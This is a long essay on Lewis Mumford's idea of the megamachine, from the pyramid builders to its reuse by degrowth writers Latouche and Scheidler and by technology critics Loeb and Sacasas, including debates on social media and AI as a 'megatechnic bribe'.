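# Later uses of Lewis Mumford's megamachine in degrowth, technology criticism and AI debates

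## What Mumford meant by the megamachine

Lewis Mumford (1895–1990), an American historian and critic of cities, architecture and technology, used the word "megamachine" for a large organisation of people, officials, soldiers and equipment that works as one machine under central command. He thought the first megamachine built the Egyptian pyramids, and that the governments, armies and laboratories of the Cold War had assembled another. Later writers have applied the word to the world market, internet companies and artificial intelligence, usually changing its meaning.

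As a boy Mumford experimented with radio and meant to become an electrical engineer, according to the author's note on the jacket of *The Myth of the Machine*. He became known instead as an architecture critic, and his history of machinery, *Technics and Civilization* (1934), was fairly hopeful about what machines would bring. His later work is much darker. Zachary Loeb writes in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail* that the death of Mumford's son Geddes on the Italian front in 1944 and the atomic bombings a year later changed his outlook.

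### From authoritarian technics to the megamachine

Mumford used "technics" to include tools, skills and the way people organise work. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) argued that two kinds, which differ in who directs the work, had existed side by side in the Near East since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small-scale production directed by the farmer or craftsman who does it, even when it involves machines. A potter who paid tribute to a tyrant, for example, still decided how to make the pot. This kind of technics is weak but durable. Authoritarian technics appeared around the fourth millennium BC, along with kingship, and joined thousands of people into "complex human machines composed of specialized, standardized, replaceable, interdependent parts". It is powerful but, Mumford thought, unstable.

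The word "megamachine" came two years later, in *The First Megamachine* (1966), where Mumford insisted that he meant "machine" literally. He used the definition of Franz Reuleaux, a nineteenth-century German engineer, who described a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with a specialised function, that operates under human control to transmit motion and perform work. The parts need not be metal, so a body of workers qualifies if each does one fixed task on command and none acts on his own impulse.

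Mumford developed the idea fully in the two-volume *The Myth of the Machine*. In the first volume, *Technics and Human Development*, Mumford (1967) described a labour machine that builds and a military machine that destroys, both run by much the same methods. He reserved "megamachine" for the whole, including all the components that Loeb quotes as "political and economic, military, bureaucratic and royal". He called the large technical systems that go with it "megatechnics".

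Mumford's claim is easier to refute if "machine" is meant literally than if it is a metaphor. If the workers were not standardised, or command was not centralised, the pyramid builders were a large, well-run workforce but not a machine.

### The pyramid builders

Mumford's main example is the Great Pyramid at Giza. King Khufu began it in the Fourth Dynasty, which Edwards (2003), in *Building the Great Pyramid*, dates to roughly 2613–2500 BC. By Mumford's figures, it is 755 feet square at the base and 481 feet high, its sides differ in length by less than eight inches, and the slab over the burial chamber weighs fifty tons. The builders had copper chisels and saws, sledges, levers and ramps, but no wheels or pulleys. Mumford argued that work so large and exact required a machine, and that since the Egyptians had no machine of wood or metal that could do it, the machine must have consisted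 of the people. This argument is not very strong, because exact joints show that Egypt had excellent masons and surveyors but are poor evidence about the men who hauled the stones. His account of how the work was organised is more persuasive.

A king whose subjects believed he was a god headed the megamachine. He punished disobedience with torture, mutilation or death, but Mumford held that force alone could never have been enough. The king also needed grain and the cooperation of the whole community, or at least its "awed submission and passive consent". The temple and palace stored surplus grain behind walls, and the officials who handed it out could control everyone who depended on it.

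Priests supplied the knowledge by watching the stars, keeping the calendar and interpreting the will of the gods, and they kept their methods secret. Mumford's explanation was that if everybody could check the priests' sources, people would see their mistakes and stop believing them infallible. He cited the Egyptian writer Ipuwer, who complained after revolutionaries had overthrown the Old Kingdom that the secrets of the temple lay bare.

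Mumford called the bureaucracy between the king and the workers the "transmission gear". It consisted of scribes, messengers, stewards and gang bosses. Mumford thought a classic bureaucracy originates nothing. Officials pass an order down without altering it, and because the order is in writing, their superiors can find out who failed to carry it out. His fullest evidence is rather late, an inscription of about 2375 BC in which an official of King Pepi I lists counts, seal-bearers, governors and mayors, each at the head of a troop. But he traced the system back to the first great stone pyramid, Djoser's at Saqqara.

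The labour came from specialised craftsmen and a much larger body of unskilled or semi-skilled men, whom officials drafted from the fields every three months. In 1966 Mumford put the force at 100,000 men, or roughly 10,000 horsepower, in a Nile Valley of at most four or five million people. His 1967 book, as Carroll (1999) quotes it in *ae fragments/mumford*, gives a range of 25,000 to 100,000 men and a minimum of 2,500 horsepower. Both estimates work out to a tenth of a horsepower per man, about 75 watts, so they differ only in the number of men. Even the lower figure is large for any time before modern engines. Smil (2017), in *Energy and Civilization*, rates a rough medieval waterwheel at less than half a horsepower, so 25,000 men working at once would have matched more than 5,000 such wheels.

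### The evidence from the workers' town

Mumford wrote before archaeologists had found out how the pyramid builders lived. From the late 1980s Mark Lehner and Zahi Hawass led excavations of a settlement and a cemetery near the Giza pyramids. They uncovered bakeries, long galleries that may have served as barracks, and the bones of many cattle, sheep and goats. The cemetery held workers buried in their own tombs, and some of the skeletons had healed fractures. Most of the settlement dates from the reigns after Khufu's, so it provides only indirect evidence about his Great Pyramid. Egyptologists now tend to estimate the workforce at 20,000 or 30,000 men. The figure of 100,000 comes from the Greek historian Herodotus, who wrote some two thousand years after the pyramid was built.

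All this counts heavily against the picture of slaves under the whip, which Mumford gave in 1964 when he wrote of "ruthless physical coercion, forced labor and slavery". By 1966 he had more or less replaced the slaves with drafted farmers whom the state fed. The concept of the megamachine requires only these farmers, who were still conscripts even if they ate beef. The excavations also support his account of how the work was organised, because baking bread for thousands every day requires the kind of stores, scribes and stewards he described.

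Mumford held that the rulers lived on a surplus which they extracted by reducing workers to penury, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that the pyramid builders ate meat. He did have a partial answer. The archaeologist Henri Frankfort had noted that the graves in one cemetery of Middle Egypt were poor while the pyramids were being built, and took this as a sign that the royal residence was draining the country of talent. The builders' good diet may therefore have come at the expense of other Egyptians.

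Mumford also claimed that the labourers gave up "any trace of autonomy" during their service. Yet he reported that work gangs left names such as "Vigorous Gang" on the blocks in red ochre, and he concluded that such men would have felt at home on an assembly line. Team pride seems at least as good an explanation for the names. The archaeological evidence supports his account of the organisation but not his claim of slavery. It is less clear whether men who signed their work were fully interchangeable parts, as the literal definition requires.

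### The modern megamachine

The ancient megamachine was fragile. When people stopped believing in the king, or an enemy defeated him, its human parts dispersed. The villages, where about nine-tenths of the population farmed, had never fully joined it and could carry on without it. Armies preserved the pattern from one empire to the next.

In *The Pentagon of Power*, the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford (1970) argued that modern states had rebuilt the whole megamachine. Nation states took over the powers of absolute monarchs and brought back compulsory service, governments put scientists to work during the First World War, and the atomic bomb project completed the rebuilding. In that project he saw the American president in the old role of king and a secret enclave of scientists in that of the priesthood, surrounded by a vastly enlarged bureaucracy, army and industry. Mumford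 thought that war drove this process, calling it "the body and soul of the megamachine", and that a constant threat of war was the surest way to hold together organisations that would otherwise pursue their own aims.

Mumford thought the Cold War had produced two megamachines, one Soviet and one American, and that they were growing alike. In a passage that Licsko (1993) quotes, the Soviet one comes to depend more on its scientists, while the American one builds up secret agencies, such as the CIA and the National Security Agency, that Congress cannot effectively control. Mumford did not think anyone had chosen this on rational grounds. He treated the wish for unlimited power as a compulsion, which Bronze Age kings could indulge mostly in fantasy and which modern technology had begun to satisfy. This explanation shows the influence of Freud, whose ideas were fundamental to Mumford's view of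 mind and history, as Swer (2004) argues in *Technics and (para)praxis*.

The biggest change was that the machine now needed few people. An Assyrian king needed an army to destroy a city, and Aztec priests had to threaten onlookers who turned away from the sacrifices in disgust. The men in the nuclear control centres, Mumford wrote, could do their job "merely by pressing a button". Automation had a similar effect on ordinary work. In 1964 he had already argued that the old system's worst weakness was its dependence on human parts who might disobey, and he believed that machines were now removing that weakness.

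Mumford, writing before anyone had a personal computer, also expected electronic communication and computers to let rulers watch everyone. In passages that Carroll reproduces, he imagined a file on each person's parentage, schooling, illnesses, marriage, income, loans and taxes, and an authority able to find and address any individual on the planet at once. Eventually "no action, no conversation" would escape it. He expected this to destroy personal autonomy as well as privacy.

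Mumford gave the ruler's place in this system to a Central Computer, the "ultimate 'decision-maker' and Divine King" in electronic form. The Central Computer makes most sense as an image of people who have stopped deciding for themselves, although some of his sentences invite reading it as a forecast of a machine that seizes power. In a letter that Loeb quotes, he feared that our lives would be "in the hands of those who control the system", meaning people rather than a machine. *Le patrimoine humain* (Mumford, 1972), the French text of a retrospective essay, has a dictator, chief of staff, party secretary or president in the king's place today, and the all-knowing computer only tomorrow. Mumford also regarded computers as closed systems that could not invent new programs, and he cited the computer trouble during the Apollo 11 moon landing to show that enthusiasts overrated them.

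Mumford insisted that the future he described was avoidable. In 1964 he called his argument a warning, not a prediction, and in 1970 he wrote that this future was possible but "not determined". In the 1964 essay, he proposed cutting the system back until it left room for human alternatives. He wanted cities redesigned for walkers, and he admired the astronaut John Glenn for taking manual control when his capsule's automatic controls malfunctioned. By the last pages of *The Pentagon of Power*, his remedy depended more on a change of belief. He wrote that for people who have thrown off their belief in the machine, "the gates of the technocratic prison will open automatically" as soon as they choose to walk out.

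That hope fits the ancient megamachine better than the modern one. Pharaoh's workforce was made up of people, so the work stopped when they stopped obeying. A system that has automated much of its work depends less on obedience, so it loses less when people withdraw it. Mumford saw part of the difficulty. He pointed out in 1972 that until 1940 four-fifths of the world's population still lived in rural areas, much as Neolithic villagers had, and such people could manage if the centre failed. That way of life was disappearing fast, which makes walking out much harder than the image of the gates suggests.

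Later writers can divide Mumford's idea into human parts, central command, secret knowledge, surveillance, a belief that sustains the whole, and a way out, and keep only some of these. Mumford himself did not treat them as equally essential. Surveillance hardly figures in his Egypt beyond the scribes' records, and human parts matter less and less in his account of the twentieth century. A system really ruled by a Central Computer would not even meet his original definition, which requires human control. Central command and secret knowledge appear in every version. So does the belief that the megamachine is irresistible and, for those who do not oppose it, beneficial in the end, which he called the myth of the machine. A writer who drops this belief will have trouble keeping Mumford's way out, which works only if belief holds the machine together.

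## Latouche and Scheidler: the world market as a megamachine

Mumford used the word "megamachine" for states headed by a ruler. The French economist Serge Latouche and the German writer Fabian Scheidler, both critics of economic growth, later applied it to the world economy, which has no ruler. Latouche is a founder of degrowth, a movement that rejects growth as a social goal and wants rich countries to plan a reduction in what they produce and consume.

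### Latouche's planetary machine

As a development economist in the 1960s, Latouche believed that only massive industrialisation could lift poor countries out of poverty. Three decades later, in *La société moderne face au défi technologique*, a lecture at Laval University in Quebec, Latouche (1998) called Africa a graveyard of development projects. He blamed planners who ignored how people lived and, for example, sent male instructors to train men where women often did the essential work.

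In the lecture, Latouche sets out the argument of his book *La Mégamachine* (1995, revised 2004). He credits Mumford with discovering that the most extraordinary machine people ever built was social organisation. He adds the Macedonian phalanx and the Ming bureaucracy to the example of pharaoh's Egypt, and then three megamachines that took shape between the world wars: the Fordist factory with its assembly line, the Nazi machine of war and extermination, and bureaucratic socialism. He says all three collapsed like giants with feet of clay. This is imprecise, since the Allied armies had to destroy the Nazi state and assembly lines are still in use. He also leaves out the American nuclear state, Mumford's main modern example.

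Their successor is the world market, which Latouche calls the "machine-universe". Giant transnational firms run it and make states, parties, trade unions and even charities work for them. It combines techniques of persuasion, such as advertising, with techniques of production, such as robotics and biotechnology. Latouche thinks that it turns people into cogs for making more cogs and that, unlike every earlier megamachine, it has no purpose beyond itself.

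Latouche changes Mumford's idea a good deal. Mumford's definition required a machine to do work under human control, and the people in charge of his megamachines had a goal. Khufu wanted a tomb, and the directors of the atomic bomb project wanted a bomb. Latouche, however, compares his planetary machine to a racing car with no driver, brakes or reverse gear. He also uses the word loosely, writing that "megamachine" is another name for what his earlier books called "the West" and "the Great Society". A term that broad is of little use for deciding which organisations are megamachines.

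### Ellul's technique and what drives the machine

The book takes its title from Mumford but much of its analysis from Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and Protestant thinker. Latouche said so in 2004, explaining that he had written the book to spread Ellul's analyses, which were then half forgotten in France and almost unknown in Italy.

Ellul used "technique" for the drive to make every activity as efficient as possible, until the means replace the ends. The term covers accounting, propaganda and administration as well as machines. Latouche illustrates it with a joke from the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen. A man invents an electric razor to save time, uses that time to invent a faster one, and then uses the extra time to work on one that is faster still, without ever asking what the time is for.

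Latouche takes a related idea, technoscience, from the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois: science and technology have merged into one enterprise in which each drives the other. On this view, modern scientists think they know a thing only when they can take it apart and make it again, so research leads to new powers almost by definition. Latouche traces the beginnings of this to Renaissance engineers, though he admits that as late as the nineteenth century most inventors were gifted tinkerers and most scientists stayed in their studies.

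The drive works in three steps. The first, which Latouche attributes to the physicist Dennis Gabor, is that people will discover whatever they can discover. No ethical or financial objection will hold them back for long. As examples, Latouche cites a failed moratorium on genetic research and space exploration, pursued despite its vast cost.

Rivalry then pushes governments and companies to build whatever they can, even if none of them wants the result. A government may doubt that a new weapon is a good idea but build it anyway, because its enemies could build it too and it suspects they have fewer scruples. Companies, including AI companies, reason the same way about their competitors.

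Finally, someone must use whatever people make. If no need for a product exists, advertising will create one. Latouche's examples are cable television and the Disney park outside Paris.

The middle step is the strongest, because it explains how sensible people can produce an outcome that none of them would choose. But it doesn't always hold. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to limit missile defences that both could have built, and the treaty lasted thirty years. Latouche could reply that thirty years is not "for long", but then it is hard to see what would count as evidence against his claim. The last step is weaker, and there is evidence against it in his own lecture. He reports that Renault developed a car that used less than two litres of fuel per hundred kilometres and never put it on the market.

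### Latouche's disagreement with Ellul

Latouche uses the Renault to explain why he doubts that technique will inevitably close in on itself and produce a totalitarian society, as Ellul feared. Latouche argues that the machine runs on several kinds of reason that interfere with one another.

Technical reason means seeking the highest yield, such as the most juice from a given weight of cane in a sugar mill. Economic reason means seeking profit, even if that requires dropping a better engine or slowing research on an AIDS vaccine because the returns are poor. Planners and economists disagree about whether a plan or a market is more efficient, and Latouche thinks the question is still open, since the giant firms that defend the market run themselves by plan. A choice that is rational for one person can also be irrational when everyone makes it. A faster car saves its driver time until enough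 people buy one and the roads jam.

Political reason conflicts with both. It concerns values presented as universal, such as human rights and democracy. Latouche follows the sociologist Jean Baudrillard in arguing that the global spread of trade destroys these values while appearing to carry them with it.

All this is good evidence against a machine that controls everything according to a single logic. It is weaker evidence that anyone can stop the machine, and Latouche does not claim otherwise. A system whose parts work badly together can still end in disaster, and Latouche still calls the megamachine "infernal" despite its contradictions.

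### Technology or capitalism

Andrew Feenberg, an American philosopher of technology, is more hopeful. He argues that every technical design contains social choices, and that citizens can make those choices differently. One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. In the first half of the nineteenth century, exploding boilers killed or injured thousands of people in the United States, and owners resisted the cost of safer ones until Congress imposed standards. Those standards were a political decision, but they have since become part of what engineers mean by a good boiler.

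In 2004 Latouche answered that he agreed with most of this, and that Ellul would have too. He conceded that Ellul had underestimated how flexible technical systems are, and added an example of his own. After gunmen murdered Chico Mendes, a Brazilian trade unionist and defender of the rainforest, in a remote Amazon town in December 1988, activists spread the news around the world through computer networks that originated in military research.

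Latouche rejected Feenberg's hope of reforming modern society from within. He wrote that lobbies make the laws behind a show of democratic procedure. In his view, redesigning technology can limit the damage, but it can't do much more until people leave the market economy. He described his position as radical opposition to market society, not to technology. Feenberg had already conceded that the participation he wanted might prove incompatible with capitalism. They disagree mainly about how far reform can go before it conflicts with capitalism, and the boilers suggest that it can go quite far.

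Two American anarchists, David Watson and Murray Bookchin, argued about this more bitterly in the 1990s. Watson, who wrote for the Detroit paper *Fifth Estate*, used Mumford's megamachine to argue that large-scale technology reshapes the society that produced it, so no one can keep the machinery and change only its owners. Bookchin replied in *Social Anarchism or Lifestyle Anarchism* (1995) that social relations determine how people use technology, rather than the reverse, and that blaming machines distracts attention from capitalism. Watson answered with a book, *Beyond Bookchin* (1996).

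The Soviet Union is hard for Bookchin to explain because it abolished private capital and still built enormous factories and dams, which did terrible damage to its rivers and air. One can reply that it was state capitalist, or that competition with the West forced it to build them, but the second reply comes close to Latouche's point about rivalry. Latouche can easily account for the Soviet case because he counts bureaucratic socialism as a megamachine in its own right. Feenberg's example of boilers is a problem for Watson because it shows people changing a technology without giving it up.

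### Learning from catastrophes

If the machine has no driver, it is unclear who could stop it. Latouche puts his hope in the "pedagogy of catastrophes". Breakdowns cause suffering that nobody should welcome, but they also make people think again, refuse and sometimes revolt. He mentions mad cow disease, which spread because farmers fed cattle the remains of other animals. His best example is the London smog of December 1952, which by his figure killed 4,000 people in five days and caused an outcry that led Parliament to pass the Clean Air Act in 1956.

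Latouche's example is a case of successful state regulation, which conflicts with his claims in the same lecture that the megamachine "escapes all regulation" and that nation states have lost any control over events. The Act let local councils ban smoke from chimneys and helped householders pay for new fireplaces, and London's air improved.

He could reply that 1956 came before the planetary machine. London's coal smoke stayed over the city, and one parliament had authority over all the chimneys. But the hole in the ozone layer was a global problem, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that caused it, many of them made by transnational firms. By 1998 that agreement was working. Ellul's followers might point out that in both cases people solved a technical problem with another technique, smokeless fuel in London and substitute chemicals for the ozone layer. That's true,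 and it suggests that after catastrophes people learn to repair the machine more readily than to leave it. They also learn best when the harm is sudden and the cause is plain, which is much less true of climate change or the loss of species.

Latouche's deeper remedy is a change of belief. He argues that people obey the machine because they believe in progress and have come to judge what is good by what they can measure. He wants to "decolonise" the imagination and to put the economy and technology back under the customs and values of society, as the economic historian Karl Polanyi thought they had been before modern markets. This is close to Mumford's hope that people will be able to leave the megamachine once they stop believing in the myth of the machine. But it does not fit well with Latouche's account of rivalry, because a company whose managers no longer believe in progress still has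 to keep up with its competitors or go bankrupt.

Even sympathetic readers have found Latouche's programme vague. The economist Timothée Parrique (2025), in *Réponse à Serge Latouche*, collected 115 definitions of degrowth from the literature and found that none was by Latouche, who prefers to call it a slogan or a "matrix" of alternatives. Parrique defines it as a democratically planned reduction of production and consumption to lighten the ecological footprint, in a spirit of social justice and with concern for well-being. He also complains that Latouche never properly says how large the reduction should be. Latouche often refers to returning to France's 1960s production levels, which Parrique calculates would mean cutting the economy by about 80 per cent. Other researchers' estimates for France include 50 and 65 per cent.

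Parrique's last complaint is about how Latouche proposes to achieve degrowth. Latouche offers eight verbs, including "re-evaluate", "relocalise" and "recycle", and lists of proposals that mix goals with the means of reaching them. Parrique compares such lists to a recipe that reads "vegetables, good taste, salt, hot, pasta, juicy".

Latouche regards this kind of calculation as a return to the economic thinking he wants people to abandon, and has dismissed academic degrowth studies as the work of opportunists. He has a point, since a society could shrink its GDP and remain just as obsessed with money. But he uses numbers himself when they suit him, and a voter who hears that the economy should contract can reasonably ask whether he means by a tenth or by four fifths. Parrique, who still considers himself Latouche's disciple, is working on detailed plans with measures for households, towns,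 states and international bodies. Such plans are worth making only if governments can steer the economy, which Latouche denies.

### Scheidler's four tyrannies

Scheidler, co-founder of the independent broadcaster Kontext TV, published *The End of the Megamachine* in German in 2015 and in English in 2020. He draws little on Mumford and openly acknowledges what he takes. In *Exit from the Megamachine*, an article based on the book, Scheidler (2016) writes, "I use the metaphor of the megamachine", and adds that others call the same thing global capitalism or the modern world-system. Mumford, by contrast, had insisted that he was not using a metaphor.

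The book tells a long history and a shorter one within it. The longer history begins about 5,000 years ago with the first city states of Mesopotamia and explains how some people came to dominate others. In an interview with Kontext TV (2022), Scheidler names four "tyrannies" that made this possible. Physical power is the violence of armies, police and warlords. Structural violence is the pressure that unequal property puts on people who own little. Ideological power presents the existing order as natural or as the will of God. The fourth, linear thinking, is the belief that rulers can control people and nature by command, as an officer controls soldiers.

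The tyrannies support one another, as Scheidler shows with the rental market in Berlin. Companies there own hundreds of thousands of apartments, so people without property have to work to pay rent. A tenant who loses his job and can't pay has to leave, and the police will remove him if he refuses. Physical force therefore backs the lease, though most tenants never see it, and because of ideology they accept the arrangement as normal. Linear thinking grew out of the experience of command. Rulers whose soldiers obeyed them imagined a god who ruled creation in the same way, and modern engineers took over the god's role. Scheidler sees plans to cool the planet by geoengineering as the latest example, and he thinks they will fail because living things depend on cycles in which every effect is also a cause.

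The system does not fully control how people use writing or the internet. Officials in Mesopotamia used writing to organise slavery and to record myths that flattered the powerful, but the Hebrew prophets later used it to attack the rich. Scheidler thinks that people can turn modern media against power in the same way. His ideologists have to argue their case in public and sometimes fail to persuade people, unlike Mumford's priests, who kept their knowledge secret.

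As *Democracy vs. the Megamachine* (CounterPunch, 2022) summarises the story, the tyrannies first peaked under Rome and receded when power was decentralised after its fall. They returned in the late Middle Ages, when Italian financiers began to pay for armies and colonies. The shorter history, that of the modern megamachine, begins at this point, about 500 years ago. For Scheidler, the endless accumulation of capital was new. The Romans and the Maya had grown rich by exploiting others, and some societies had ruined their own land, but none had depended on making money multiply for ever.

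Scheidler's best illustration is the joint-stock company, which is about 400 years old. Whatever its chairman's character or views on climate change, he must improve the quarterly results or lose his job. Scheidler's explanation resembles Latouche's account of rivalry but gives the state a bigger role. Latouche thinks global markets have taken power from governments, while Scheidler thinks markets have never been able to work without states, which enforce property rights, build infrastructure, defend trade routes and absorb losses. The bank rescues of 2008 support Scheidler's view.

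### Breakdown and exit

Scheidler expects the machine to run into two limits. The first is a shortage of customers. Companies hold down wages, so people cannot afford what the companies produce, and money goes into speculation that ends in ever deeper crashes. Taxing wealth and spending the proceeds might get the machine going again, but it would then sooner reach the second limit, the destruction of soils, water, forests and the climate.

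Scheidler dismisses the idea that green technology could separate growth from this damage. He recalls that enthusiasts in the 1990s promised computers would save paper and reduce traffic. Instead, German freight transport grew by about a third in fifteen years, and Germans came to use as much paper as 1.5 billion Africans and Latin Americans together. These figures are selective. Germany's greenhouse gas emissions fell by more than 40 per cent between 1990 and 2023, while its economy grew. A defender of Scheidler can fairly answer that this is too slow, and that part of the pollution moved abroad with the factories. But the fall in emissions still counts against Scheidler's claim that real relief is impossible unless the economy shrinks.

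Scheidler gives no date for the breakdown and says that nobody can know whether a fairer or a more unjust world will follow. The alternatives he proposes include local economies that serve the common good, decentralised energy, patent-free products and, above all, changes in ownership. To achieve them, ecovillages, striking nurses and campaigners against evictions would have to join forces and occupy the political space that opens up as the old order decays. His models in 2016 were Barcelona and A Coruña, two Spanish cities where citizens' movements had recently won control of the local government. Both cities remained part of the world market while the movements governed, and voters removed the movement in A Coruña in 2019 and the one in Barcelona in 2023.

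The historian Felipe Fernández-Armesto wrote the harshest review, *Fabian Scheidler* (2023), which lists dozens of errors. He points out that Columbus did not kidnap 500 men on his first voyage, that the Ottoman conquest of Constantinople did not block the trade routes to Asia, and that hierarchy did not begin in the Bronze Age. Some of his other corrections are matters of opinion, and at least one is wrong. He scoffs at the statement that fascism was born after the First World War, although Mussolini founded his movement in 1919. He also gets the first name of René Girard, who wrote *Violence and the Sacred*, wrong. Still, enough of his corrections are right to show that Scheidler is unreliable on details.

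Fernández-Armesto also sees a contradiction in the book's plan, because if structural violence is as old as the Bronze Age, the modern world-system cannot be responsible for the world's ills. Scheidler can answer that the means of domination are old but the drive to accumulate without end is, in his view, recent. But the shorter history then explains nearly all of the ecological crisis, and the first 4,500 years become background.

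Fernández-Armesto's point about the state is more damaging. Scheidler treats the state as one of the pillars of the machine, yet he needs it to expropriate the rich and then serve the common good, and he does not explain how it would come to do this. Fernández-Armesto finds the same paradox in Marx. Fernández-Armesto doesn't defend capitalism, and allows that Marx was perhaps right about it, or less wrong than his critics supposed. But he thinks Scheidler has overlooked how popular growth and consumption are with the voters on whom his democratic remedies depend. Scheidler can explain why a tenant has to earn the rent, but he has much less to say about why people who could live on less would rather have more.

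## Loeb and Sacasas: why people go along with the machine

Mumford answered the question that Scheidler leaves open. In the 1960s few Americans worked under threat of punishment, yet most seemed content with a system that he believed was taking away their freedom. He attributed this partly to a belief and partly to a bribe. Two American writers have since asked why people put up with digital technology that they complain about. Zachary Loeb, a historian of technology at Purdue University, builds directly on Mumford. L. M. Sacasas, who writes the newsletter The Convivial Society, relies mostly on other thinkers, though some readers take him for a follower of Mumford.

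### The myth and the bribe

The belief is Mumford's myth of the machine, the idea that the megamachine is both irresistible and beneficial. He described the bribe in his 1964 essay, which asked why his age had "surrendered so easily" to authoritarian technics. He answered that the modern system, unlike the brutal ones of the past, followed the democratic principle that everyone should have a share in its goods. It gave ordinary people food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities that even a privileged few had hardly known before. In return, they had to ask for nothing the system did not provide and accept everything it did, in whatever quantity suited the system. Mumford called this a "magnificent bribe", and later the megatechnic bribe. In *The Pentagon of Power*, he added that rewards had partly replaced the open coercion of the ancient megamachine.

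Mumford meant "magnificent" more or less sincerely. As Loeb points out in *The Magnificent Bribe* (Real Life, 2021), Mumford rode in cars, flew on planes and telephoned his friends. His 1970 list of bribes included refrigerators, washing machines, television sets and the computer, and he wrote that nobody should disparage such things arbitrarily, let alone reject them "out of hand". He wanted people to weigh the drawbacks before they accepted, and to ask whether something attractive now would still seem worthwhile in the long run.

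The condition that people must take everything seems exaggerated. A family in 1964 could buy a refrigerator and do without a television. Mumford was more convincing when he warned that once people opt for the system, "no further choice remains". Cars, which he complained were destroying cities, are an example. When few people own one, a driver gains a good deal and others lose little. But once most people do, shops move to the edge of town, bus companies cut their routes, and someone who never wanted a car has to buy one to get to work.

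The belief and the bribe can work separately, which matters for Mumford's hope that people will walk out once they stop believing. Someone can think that the system is harmful and that people could resist it, and still want the washing machine. Loeb argues that people go along more because of the bribe than because they believe the myth. If he is right, showing people that the myth is false will not free many of them, because they would also have to give up the bribe.

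### From bribe to blackmail

By the time Loeb wrote his 2018 essay, hardly anyone still needed persuading to use a computer, and many people had come to dislike services they used every day. Loeb argues that people keep using these services because they would lose too much by leaving. He calls this pressure megatechnic blackmail and sees it as an addition to the bribe, which does not explain very well why people would stay in a bargain they regret.

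His main example is Facebook. The first users joined because it offered them something new and enjoyable, and their enthusiasm persuaded a second wave to follow. As friends and relatives arrived, other ways of keeping in touch fell out of use, and new social networks could not compete because nobody's friends were on them. By 2021 Loeb was calling Facebook essential infrastructure for many people around the world. Meanwhile its users had learned about its faults. Those who now distrusted the company had little more to gain from Facebook, but they found that if they left, they would no longer know what was going on around them.

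Loeb cites other scholars in support. José van Dijck, who wrote a history of social media, concluded that opting out was "hardly an option". Laura Portwood-Stacer, who studied people who stayed off Facebook, described abstaining as a privilege not everyone has. Neither observation shows how many people would leave if they could do so easily.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues came closer to measuring this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while everyone else stayed. But they would pay $28 to have their fellow students leave TikTok along with them, and $10 for Instagram. This closely matches what Loeb describes, since a student who would pay to have TikTok gone from her university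 is probably not on it for its benefits alone.

"Blackmail" is still a slightly misleading word, since a blackmailer makes threats. A student stays on Instagram mostly because the other students are there, and the company that owns it doesn't have to threaten anybody.

Loeb also uses the word for the ridicule that meets anyone who challenges the whole system. He notices that critics who write for a popular audience begin by promising that they are not against technology, because they fear being dismissed as cranks. He writes that people may say "don't use Facebook" but not "don't use the Internet". That seems roughly true, but the simplest reason is that few readers could manage without the internet. Few people probably stay online because they fear ridicule, though it may keep critics quiet.

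Loeb at first finds Google, Facebook and Amazon, which record what people search for, buy and like, "almost scarily apt manifestations of the megamachine". But he concludes that they are only examples of megatechnics and that the megamachine is the broader system to which they all belong, so someone who leaves Facebook for a rival is still part of it. This use of the word is closer to Mumford's than applying it to a single firm would be.

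In 2021 Loeb put AI on a list of new bribes, along with virtual reality headsets, self-driving cars and NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that were then selling for large sums. The NFT market collapsed the following year, which suggests that people can refuse a bribe when the goods are poor. AI has worked much better as a bribe. LibrarianShipwreck's blog post *The bargain we are being asked to ratify* (2 March 2025) takes its title from Mumford's 1964 essay and has the subtitle "AI as technological bribery".

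### Sacasas's myth of the machine

In 2022 Sacasas published an essay called *The Myth of the Machine*. He says in his first footnote that he uses the phrase "independently of Mumford's argument". The blog (Roughly) Daily, understandably given the title, wrongly presented the essay as "a riff on Lewis Mumford".

Sacasas argues that modern people took the machine as a model for much else because a machine runs by itself and is impartial. In the seventeenth century, philosophers and scientists looked for objective knowledge, which would not depend on the observer. In the eighteenth, liberals designed political and legal institutions meant to be impartial between religions and ideas of the good life. In the nineteenth, people came to think of technology as a neutral tool that usually did good, and to measure progress by it. Sacasas uses "myth" to mean a pattern that people tried to follow, not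 a falsehood, although he thinks they never achieved objectivity, impartiality or neutrality.

Sacasas then describes how people lost faith in each ideal. Scholars began to doubt objective knowledge in the late nineteenth century. Bureaucracies turned out to be maddening to deal with and often unfair. Faith in neutral technology lasted longest, and he thinks it did a lot to hold American society together until smartphones and social media damaged that faith.

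On this view, AI is an attempt to rescue the old ideals. People had tried to make human judgement more like a machine's, and now they propose to hand it over to machines altogether. Earlier thinkers sought objectivity by standing back from the world, while the builders of AI seek it by collecting enormous amounts of data and finding patterns that no person could see. Sacasas expects the attempt to fail once people realise that these systems are not neutral either.

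This fits software that scores job applicants or advises judges on bail, which companies have sold as fairer than human decisions. It fits chatbots less well, because most people who ask one to write an email or fix some code want to save time and don't much care whether it is impartial.

Sacasas's myth, unlike Mumford's, is therefore that the machine is fair. Mumford expected people to become free once they stopped believing in his myth, but Sacasas fears that people who stop believing in the machine's fairness will have no agreed way to settle their quarrels. He fears this because he accepts the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's view that Europeans adopted these ideals partly to end the violence that followed the Reformation.

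He may also have announced the end of the myth too early. In 2022 he wrote that the belief that technology is neutral had waned across much of society, though not entirely. Four years later, in *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, he complains that the same belief is still "broadly entrenched".

One passage in the 2022 essay describes what Mumford called the megatechnic bribe, without using the term. Sacasas suggests that material abundance hid the failure of modern institutions for a long time, and that citizens "became consumers and, by and large, made peace with the exchange". He knew Mumford's version, since he had reproduced the passage about the bribe without comment on his older blog, in *The Magnificent Bribe* (The Frailest Thing, 2018). An interviewer for Connective Tissue, another newsletter, describes The Convivial Society as grounded in the writings of Mumford, the social critic Ivan Illich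 and the philosopher Hannah Arendt, though Illich and Arendt are much easier to find than Mumford in what Sacasas writes about AI.

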